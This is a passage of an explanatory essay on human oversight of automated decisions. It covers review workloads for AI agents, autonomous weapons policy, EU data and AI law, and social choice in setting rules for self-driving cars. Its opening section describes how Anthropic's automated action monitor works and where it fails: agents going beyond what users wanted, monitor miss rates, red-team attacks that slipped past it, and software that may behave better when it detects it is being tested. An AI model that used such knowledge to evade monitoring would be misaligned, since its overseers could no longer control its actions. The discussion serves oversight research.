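Even people who never tire can review only so much. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each of which takes 20 consequential actions an hour, and sends 10 percent of those actions to a person who needs two minutes for each. The number of people reviewing at any moment has to be at least

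$$\frac{50 \times 20 \times 0.10 \times 2}{60} \approx 3.3$$

That would take more than three full-time reviewers working without breaks or gaps between requests. Requests arrive unevenly, as with the robots in the fan-out formula, so the company would need perhaps five people to keep the queue short. If the agents worked around the clock, keeping 3.3 reviewers on duty at all times would require 14 people on 40-hour contracts, again without breaks. Reviewing every consequential action would take ten times as many people.

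Some organisations run far more than 50 agents. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At the rates in the example, 2,000 people would have to be reviewing their actions at any one time. Anthropic's agents may take fewer consequential actions than those in the example, but the company counted more than a billion agent decisions in August. Reviewing all of them at two minutes each would have occupied about 200,000 people full time for the month.

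Anthropic uses an automated monitor to check every action by its AI agents before it happens. In August the monitor blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000. A second system reads records of what the agents have done and flags roughly 100,000 of them each week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person, which would be slightly more than one full-time job if each took an hour.

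Human reviewers are scarce even when they review finished work instead of single actions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Ways to review less

One way to reduce the load is to send people only the actions that could do serious or permanent harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent may read files and search text unchecked. It may also edit files inside the project, because version control keeps the old copies. Everything else, such as running a command or fetching a web page, goes to the automated reviewer.

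In its study of customers' agents, Anthropic classified only 0.8 percent of tool calls as irreversible. If the same share of the example's 1,000 consequential actions an hour were irreversible, a person would have eight to review, which would take 16 minutes. The true share would probably be higher, since the 1,000 actions already exclude trivial ones.

Handing over risky actions for approval depends on recognising which actions are risky. Uploading code to a company's own server is routine, but uploading it to a public server is a leak, and Anthropic had to give its reviewer information about destinations to tell the two apart. Calling an action reversible can also be misleading, because restoring a deleted customer database doesn't help the customers who needed it in the meantime. An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look safe.

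Another method is to check a random sample. Reviewing 1 percent of the 1,000 actions takes 20 minutes of each hour and gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agents go wrong, but it prevents little harm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer will catch about one every 100 hours, while another 99 go through.

The automated reviewer checks every action and takes little human time, and its weaknesses are better documented than most. Anthropic built it with two stages. A fast filter approves or rejects each action, leaning towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about the actions the filter flags. Of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent.

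The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's requests, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. The reviewer doesn't see the results of the agent's searches either, because a web page could contain text written to hijack it. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

The reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls the reviewer clearly better for people who had turned the checks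 off, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every request carefully.

A reviewer of this kind also changes which cases people see. Auto mode usually returns a blocked request to the agent, which looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it falls back on the user, so a person gets involved when an agent keeps attempting blocked actions. But an action that the reviewer wrongly allows in a close call never reaches anyone, so this isn't deferral in Mozannar and Sontag's sense. The reviewer is also a Claude model, so it may share the agent's misunderstandings.

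Outside attackers can help find such gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against those that had worked. The reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In September it proposed that AI companies report how much of their agents' activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag an agent's behaviour, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A monitor that missed half of all harmful actions could still look good on all three measures. Companies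 could measure how many it misses by planting harmful requests, as airports plant pictures of weapons in baggage X-rays.

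## Human control as a legal requirement, since 2012

A software company can decide which of its agents' actions need a person's approval, but many people want the law to require a person to be involved in decisions to kill someone, jail them or refuse them credit. French law restricted automated decisions about people as early as 1978, but the argument over weapons turned "human in the loop" into a political phrase.

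### What the Pentagon requires

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them (Human Rights Watch, 2012). The report sorted weapons by whether a person was in, on or out of the loop. According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, these categories sharpened a debate in which people had confused autonomous weapons with drones, which still have a pilot in the loop even when the pilot fires from another continent.

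The report also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but could supervise it so little that they were effectively out of the loop. People who repeat the three categories tend to leave out this qualification.

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch (2013) described as the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the quoted wording.

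The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as DefenseScoop (2023) explains. Missiles that lock on after launch fall into this category. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further input, even if an operator can override it.

The department has never defined "appropriate". American diplomats told a UN meeting in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that judgement over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander could therefore comply when releasing a weapon to attack any enemy radar in a certain area for the next hour, although nobody picks the individual radars. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank,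 pointed out that the phrase had been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. The policy covers only the Department of Defense, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it doesn't bind the CIA or the police.

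Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. This exemption applies only if the targets are objects, not people. It is understandable, since nobody can individually approve a shot at each of 30 incoming rockets. But it means the department relies on an operator's override when there is the least time to use it.

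### A veto that nobody used

The Patriot air defence system showed the problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery can either wait for an operator to approve each launch or launch automatically unless an operator stops it.

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the battery received no identification signal from it. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

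Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, Paul Scharre writes that the operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and received an order to make their launchers ready. They hadn't yet decided to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

People had the authority to prevent both shootdowns. The first crew accepted a wrong classification, and in the second case someone would have had to intervene before realising there was anything to stop. A US Defense Science Board task force concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that future crews needed more involvement and control. It also noted that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a very rare failure was likely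 to kill someone.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a stricter standard than simply having a person press a button. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes later set out its requirements: the technology must be predictable, its users must have accurate information about the target, the surroundings and how the weapon works, a person must be able to act in time, and somebody must be accountable. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a minute to decide and a button to press, but its information was wrong.

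The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) gave the idea a more general form, with two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. Giving someone a veto does not guarantee that either condition is met. A system could also meet both without anyone approving its individual actions, which makes the standard less useful to someone who wants a simple ban.

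The main argument for a ban is based on the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Human Rights Watch doubted that machines could do either, and thought the law would deter less because it would be hard to hold anyone accountable. Some supporters also argue that it violates human dignity for a person to die because of a machine's decision, however accurate it is.

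Opponents of a ban answer that soldiers also kill civilians, out of fear, anger or exhaustion. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might eventually follow the law of war better, since they needn't protect themselves and can wait before shooting. Others object that a ban would be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. Whether machines will obey the law better than soldiers is an empirical question that better machines could settle, but they could not settle the argument from dignity.

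In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross took a middle position, calling for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and for limits on where and when militaries use the rest, and against which targets. These rules would allow a Patriot to defend a base against missiles, but they would not have made the Tornado's crew any safer.

### The talks and the dispute of 2026

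UN discussions began after 117 parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The talks work by consensus, so any government can block a treaty. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia voting against it. The expert group's mandate was to agree on elements of a possible instrument and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. More than a decade of meetings has so far produced principles but no binding rule.

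Meanwhile Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, Anthropic insisted that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the underlying problem is disagreement over what an autonomous weapon is.

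They also disagreed about who may set the limit. A company may know best where its model fails, but nobody elected it, and a military can't easily plan around a tool that the supplier may restrict. In June 2026 President Trump sided with the military. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to human-on-the-loop than human-in-the-loop control.

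Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, and by October no news outlet appears to have reported a revised text.

A revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against over-reliance on AI without oversight. When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so the reply can be consistent with what the doctrine says about future systems.

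Monitoring also needs staff. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, and officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February.

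### Decisions based solely on a machine

How the laws on decisions about people apply also depends on what the human decision-maker actually does. The French data protection law of January 1978 prohibited courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile at all, and prohibited administrators and private companies from basing one on such a profile alone.

European law adopted the weaker version. The 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on" automated processing that evaluated things like their work or creditworthiness. In 1992, while drafting the directive and several years before the experiments on automation bias, the European Commission had worried that a computer's answer looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. But the word "solely"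 excluded such cases from the rule, because a person who always follows the computer still formally makes the decision.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions made solely by automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

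A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that companies can escape these protections just by setting up a human review department. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidelines that require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no evidence that their involvement was more than symbolic.

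The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The lender could argue that its employee had decided and that Article 22 therefore didn't apply. The court closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

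A company that produces scores now has to check how its customers use them to know whether Article 22 applies. The court didn't define "strongly." Suppose a bank employee refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score. As with the approval rates in Claude Code, that figure alone can't show whether the employee is really deciding. A court would also need to know what the employee looked at and whether the two exceptions were the right ones.

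From 2014, software in Poland's unemployment offices sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They had little time, and some worried about having to justify a change to a supervisor. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR gives people a right against certain automated decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves. Article 14 of the Act sets out how people must be able to oversee systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing.

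Paragraph 1 requires the company that develops the system (the provider) to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Paragraph 2 requires this oversight to aim at preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer).

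Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate. Each ability has a known difficulty:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Why it is hard |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Attention fades when anomalies are rare |
| Remain aware of automation bias | In Skitka's experiments, training reduced wrong actions but not missed events |
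| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations can strengthen misplaced trust |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The overseer has to know when it is wrong |
| Stop the system safely | The fault may do its harm first |

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. If each person wrongly accepts 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both accept 4 percent. But two people looking at the same pair of similar faces may well make the same mistake. If the second person accepts half of the false matches that the first accepted, both accept 10 percent.

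Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This matters because a provider can't control how many cases a bank gives each employee. But Article 14 doesn't specify how a provider should show that overseers catch errors. Overseers may still approve nearly everything even if the system has a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button.

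These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Can officials do the job?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green objects that all of them assume people can provide the required oversight, whereas the evidence suggests that they can't. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can buy a questionable algorithm and answer criticism by pointing to the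 official who makes the final decision.

A Wisconsin case illustrates his second objection. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had consulted COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending by a method its maker keeps secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court accepted the secret method partly because judges kept their discretion, but it couldn't know how much the score would influence a judge who had read the warnings.

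Kosuke Imai and colleagues have since tested such influence in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomly determined whether a judge would see a risk assessment when deciding on what terms to release an arrested person before trial. Over nearly 1,900 cases, the assessment made little overall difference to the decisions. In a later analysis, it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of decisions to impose cash bail, though replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. These results weaken the case for using the algorithm, but they also count against the idea that judges simply follow algorithmic recommendations.

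A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment before setting bail but let them override its recommendations, which they did. Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million cases and found that bail practices changed significantly at first, but releases before trial rose only slightly, and the changes eroded over time as judges mostly returned to their earlier practices. The data don't show that the judges' overrides were better than the recommendations.

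Good oversight means neither following an algorithm too closely nor ignoring it. Call-screening workers at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed this to some extent. A technical fault had caused the agency's software to display wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that workers, who didn't know about the fault, were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. The workers could also see information about the family that didn't depend on the score. The study's finding is probably the best evidence against a blanket claim that officials can't oversee an algorithm.

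Discrimination is harder to catch, because it may show only as a pattern across many decisions that each look reasonable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent it, in an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated by gender or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

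The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. They made less biased choices with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still influenced those choices. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. The decisions were hypothetical, without the auditors and complaints a real bank would have.

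Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency later reviewed the accusations and found that well over 80 percent of those the software made by itself were wrong. When an employee had some part in the decision, about 44 percent were wrong, which is still a high error rate for a system with a human in the loop. The cases that reached employees may have been different, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference in error rates.

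Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that workload explains part of this, since human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). Nevertheless, Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

### The moral crumple zone

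An overseer who can't prevent a mistake may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest to an automated system its "moral crumple zone" when that person takes the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it. The term refers to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A control room light went out when the signal to close the valve was sent, whether or not the valve closed. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling. Early accounts emphasised operator error, though the operators had made a reasonable inference from a misleading panel. The operator in the Tempe crash is a harder case because she was distracted, but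 nobody else faced charges.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons worry that nobody will be accountable. Elish identifies a different danger, that one person will be easy to hold legally responsible and nobody will look further. Article 14 could have this effect if a bank names an overseer, gives her 200 files a day, and presents her signature as proof of compliance. But the designers shouldn't take all the blame, because an overseer who has the time and information to catch an error and doesn't bother deserves some of it. A fair rule would hold people responsible in proportion to the control they actually had.

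### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Defenders of human involvement can accept much of this evidence. They want more from a person than accuracy, and there are better roles for a person than reviewing every decision.

Human review can work better at the point of appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications for benefits and 5 percent of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all will find an error in about one file in 20. If half of the 500 people wrongly refused appeal, and 2 percent of the rest do, the reviewer gets 440 appeals, of which 250, or 57 percent, are justified. Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have somebody reconsider it, therefore avoids the rare-fault problem that makes routine monitoring so hard. Applicants can also supply facts that the software never had.

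But it does nothing for the other 250, who may not know that the decision was wrong or may not have time to fight it. An appeal works best if people learn why they were refused. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. The case concerned an Austrian woman who had been denied a mobile phone contract. With weapons, an appeal would come after the harm was done.

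Dignity is a different kind of reason for requiring human control. Many people feel that a decision to imprison someone or take away their child should come from a person who can understand what it means, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, has made a related argument about individual justice, which requires judging each case on its own merits, whereas an algorithm gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. These arguments support requiring a person who actually considers the case, since having a clerk approve a score in ten seconds is no more respectful than leaving the decision to the software.

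Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that its planned oversight will work. It could, for instance, give its officials 200 test files with wrong recommendations, mixed in with files whose recommendations are sound. If the officials rejected 80 percent of the 200 wrong recommendations, the agency would know their true rate to within about 6 percentage points, although officials who know about a test will probably try harder. The agency would need to check separately that they weren't rejecting good recommendations too.

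Some agencies would fail such a test and drop a system that was better than what they already had. Officials without software also discriminate and make mistakes, so a sensible version of the rule would compare the new arrangement with the old one rather than with perfection. Test results alone can't determine how many wrongful refusals are acceptable, or who should bear them. Green would therefore require the agency to submit its evidence to public review and get democratic approval for the system before anyone could use it.

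## The argument that one supervisor cannot stand for society, since 2016

Rahwan begins his objection to relying on a human in the loop by asking who decides which errors are acceptable and who bears them. Ito (2016), then director of the MIT Media Lab, credited him that June with the phrase "society in the loop". Rahwan published an essay under that title in August 2016 and a longer paper in 2017.

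### From supervisor to contract

Rahwan starts with a pilot overseeing an autopilot. Everyone on board wants the plane to land safely, so the pilot doesn't have to decide whose wishes count. The pilot only needs to check that the autopilot is achieving that shared goal.

Software that drives millions of cars affects people whose interests conflict. If a car brakes hard whenever something moves near the kerb, pedestrians are safer, but passengers get a rougher ride and perhaps more rear-end collisions. A fleet supervisor can check whether the cars follow their rules, but she can't learn from watching them how to divide the risk between people inside the cars and people outside. If she decides this herself, she is making policy for everyone on the road.

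Rahwan therefore wants society to agree on two things before anyone checks compliance. It has to settle trade-offs between values, such as privacy and security when cars film every street they drive down. It also has to settle who benefits and who pays, for instance how passengers and pedestrians share the safety gains from driverless cars. His formula is

$$\text{society-in-the-loop} = \text{human-in-the-loop} + \text{social contract}$$

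In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement by which people accept a government's power in return for order and protection. Thomas Hobbes used the idea in 1651 to justify a very powerful ruler, and later philosophers added ways to hold rulers to account. Rahwan's "algorithmic social contract" is a pact among the people a system affects, with software carrying out the terms. As in a democracy, most people would stay out of the details but could replace those who handle them.

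The line between contested and uncontested goals is less sharp than the example of the pilot suggests. People who live under a flight path may want the plane to land somewhere else. The pilot can ignore that dispute because public authorities have already set the routes and noise rules. This supports Rahwan's argument, since aviation also needed a political settlement before a pilot could simply supervise.

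### Three gaps and a slow loop

Rahwan names three gaps between today's systems and such a contract. One is that lawyers and ethicists, though good at spotting moral hazards, can't always state values in a form that engineers can build. A programmer can't work out from "respect pedestrians" how far from the kerb a car should drive, or how likely a collision must be before it brakes.

Another gap is in measuring harm to third parties, which economists call negative externalities. Regulators already weigh such harm when they set speed limits. A limit of zero would eliminate road deaths, but they look for a balance that people will accept. While a speed limit is a single number that anyone can read, a driverless car's software has many settings that shift risk between passengers and pedestrians. If the software learns from experience, the balance can change without anyone choosing to change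 it.

The last gap is in verifying compliance. Rahwan doesn't think reading source code would help much, because a learning system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. He suggests that auditors test cars in simulated traffic. But a car's software might detect the test, perhaps because the simulation contains too many moral dilemmas, and behave better than it does on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar in emissions tests. Auditors would therefore also have to monitor cars in real traffic.

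If the auditors count deaths in real traffic, they will need years to detect a change in risk. Suppose that under the agreed rules a fleet would kill 10 pedestrians a year on average, and a software update raises the average to 12. The yearly count typically varies by about 3 through chance alone, so one year's figure can't reveal the change. After ten years the expected excess is 20 deaths, about twice the typical random variation over that period, but the company will have changed the software many times by then. Auditors would have to use more frequent events, such as near misses, and show that these predict deaths.

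The whole loop is also slow. Rahwan compares it to public feedback on laws and regulations, which works on a different timescale from an operator's frequent small decisions, though he expects better data to speed it up. As with the delayed arm on the Moon, a correction may arrive after the situation has changed. What people want may also have changed by then, partly because of the technology itself, whereas an autopilot doesn't change the height its pilot wants. Rahwan gives the example of smartphones, which changed people's expectations of privacy.

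### What people want for others and for themselves

Even a public that could answer quickly might give two incompatible answers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76 percent of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Respondents generally wanted cars to minimise deaths but were much less willing to buy such a car.

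| What respondents rated, on scales up to 100 | Median |
|---|---|
| The most moral programming, from protecting the passenger at all costs (0) to minimising deaths (100) | 85 |
| Likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers, with a family member on board | 50 |
| Likelihood of buying a car that minimises deaths, with a family member on board | 19 |
| Likelihood of buying a driverless car if the government does not regulate such choices | 59 |
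| Likelihood of buying one if the government requires cars to minimise deaths | 21 |

These figures come from three of the surveys, each with different respondents. Bonnefon and colleagues call the pattern a social dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to make a choice that leaves the group worse off. Suppose a self-protective car reduces its owner's risk by 1 unit and increases other people's risk by 3 units in total. Each buyer is safer choosing it, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk falls by 1 unit because of their own car and rises by 3 because of other people's, a net increase of 2.

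A law could remove the temptation by requiring all cars to minimise deaths, but respondents disliked that idea too. Even when they imagined only themselves being sacrificed to save ten pedestrians, their average support for government regulation was between 36 and 48 out of 100. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law might increase deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. If driverless cars would prevent 500 deaths a year and the sacrifice rule another 5, a one-year delay would lead to 500 deaths, which the rule would take 100 years to offset.

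The respondents were Mechanical Turk workers paid 25 cents each, and the scenarios left out uncertainty about who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues also cautioned that these were opinions about a very new issue and might not last. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues found that people in a virtual driving experiment generally steered to spare the larger number of avatars, so the preference for fewer deaths doesn't appear only in questionnaires. The purchase figures are less secure because respondents were guessing about a product nobody could buy in 2015, and robotaxi passengers today are choosing a ride rather than buying a car.

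Still, the surveys add to Rahwan's argument. He writes mainly about groups with conflicting interests, but in the surveys the same person wants one rule as a citizen and another as a customer. A company that studies its sales and a government that studies opinion polls could therefore both claim to be following the public.

### Why a vote does not settle it

Rahwan suggests that social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, could help negotiate the trade-offs. The most familiar such method is a majority vote.

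Imagine that 60 people who mostly ride and 40 who mostly walk vote on a rule that makes cars swerve less readily. It reduces each rider's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million and increases each walker's by 4 in a million. Counting a reduction as a gain, the total is

$$60 \times 1 - 40 \times 4 = -100$$

The rule passes by 60 votes to 40, although it increases the group's total risk by 100 in a million. A vote records which side each person is on but not how much they stand to gain or lose.

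If the units were money, everyone could do better than under the rule by bargaining. The walkers could offer 2 each to stop it, and the 80 units they raised would give each rider 1.33, more than the rule would. But a city's pedestrians and passengers can't easily meet to make such a deal, and many people would object to pedestrians having to pay for their safety.

With three options, a majority may not even have a consistent preference. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three policies for a city's driverless cars:

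| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Protect passengers | Minimise deaths | Drive slowly everywhere |
| Pedestrians | Minimise deaths | Drive slowly everywhere | Protect passengers |
| Parents who ride with children | Drive slowly everywhere | Protect passengers | Minimise deaths |

Commuters and parents prefer protecting passengers to minimising deaths. Commuters and pedestrians prefer minimising deaths to driving slowly. But pedestrians and parents prefer driving slowly to protecting passengers, so majority preferences form a cycle. If the city votes on two policies first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

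Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in 1951 that changing the voting method can't fully solve this. He asked for a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets these conditions, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
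- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With at least two people and three or more options, no method meets all five. A vote can still work when people's rankings happen to fit together. Economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting avoids circles when the options lie along one scale and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that no single scale fits all three rankings in a circle like the city's. A regulator could therefore avoid the circle by asking for one number, such as how much extra risk passengers should accept to spare a pedestrian one unit of risk. The middle voter's favourite would then win, but that wouldn't help the 40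 walkers, because the middle voter would be a rider.

Arrow's methods use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add up different people's satisfaction. If he was right, the total of minus 100 can't measure happiness, but it can still measure risk, because adding up people's chances of dying gives the expected number of deaths. So for cars, Rahwan's second gap matters more than voting. Good measurements of who bears how much risk would give the public information that rankings don't contain.

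Rahwan also mentions a way to avoid voting. Philosopher Derek Leben proposed that cars choose as rational people would if they didn't know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian. Leben thinks such people would make the worst outcome as good as possible. Suppose that staying on course gives each of ten pedestrians a 30 percent chance of dying, while swerving gives the passenger a 40 percent chance. Under this rule the car stays on course, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 30 percent instead of 40, although the expected number of deaths is three instead of 0.4. Many people would reject that result, so this method too needs public agreement before anyone programs it into a car.

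### The voting rule inside preference training

Training a model on people's comparisons combines their preferences without requiring developers to choose a voting rule. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which rule the usual training method applies when raters disagree.

The reward model in RLHF gives each option a single score and normally doesn't know who made each comparison. If 60 percent of raters prefer one option and 40 percent the other, it treats their disagreement as noise. At the best fit, the number of wins that it predicts for each option matches the number in the data. If every pair appears equally often, the highest score therefore goes to the option that wins most often on average:

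$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \ne a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

where $n$ is the number of options. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting system that Jean-Charles de Borda defended in the eighteenth century, in which each voter's ranking gives an option one point for every rival below it.

Suppose a company trains its cars this way, using comparisons from the same 60 riders and 40 walkers. It offers them three kinds of driving: protecting passengers, minimising deaths, and minimising deaths but with needlessly jerky braking. The riders rank them in that order. The walkers put minimising deaths first, the jerky version second and protecting passengers last.

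| Option | Wins against the other two | Average |
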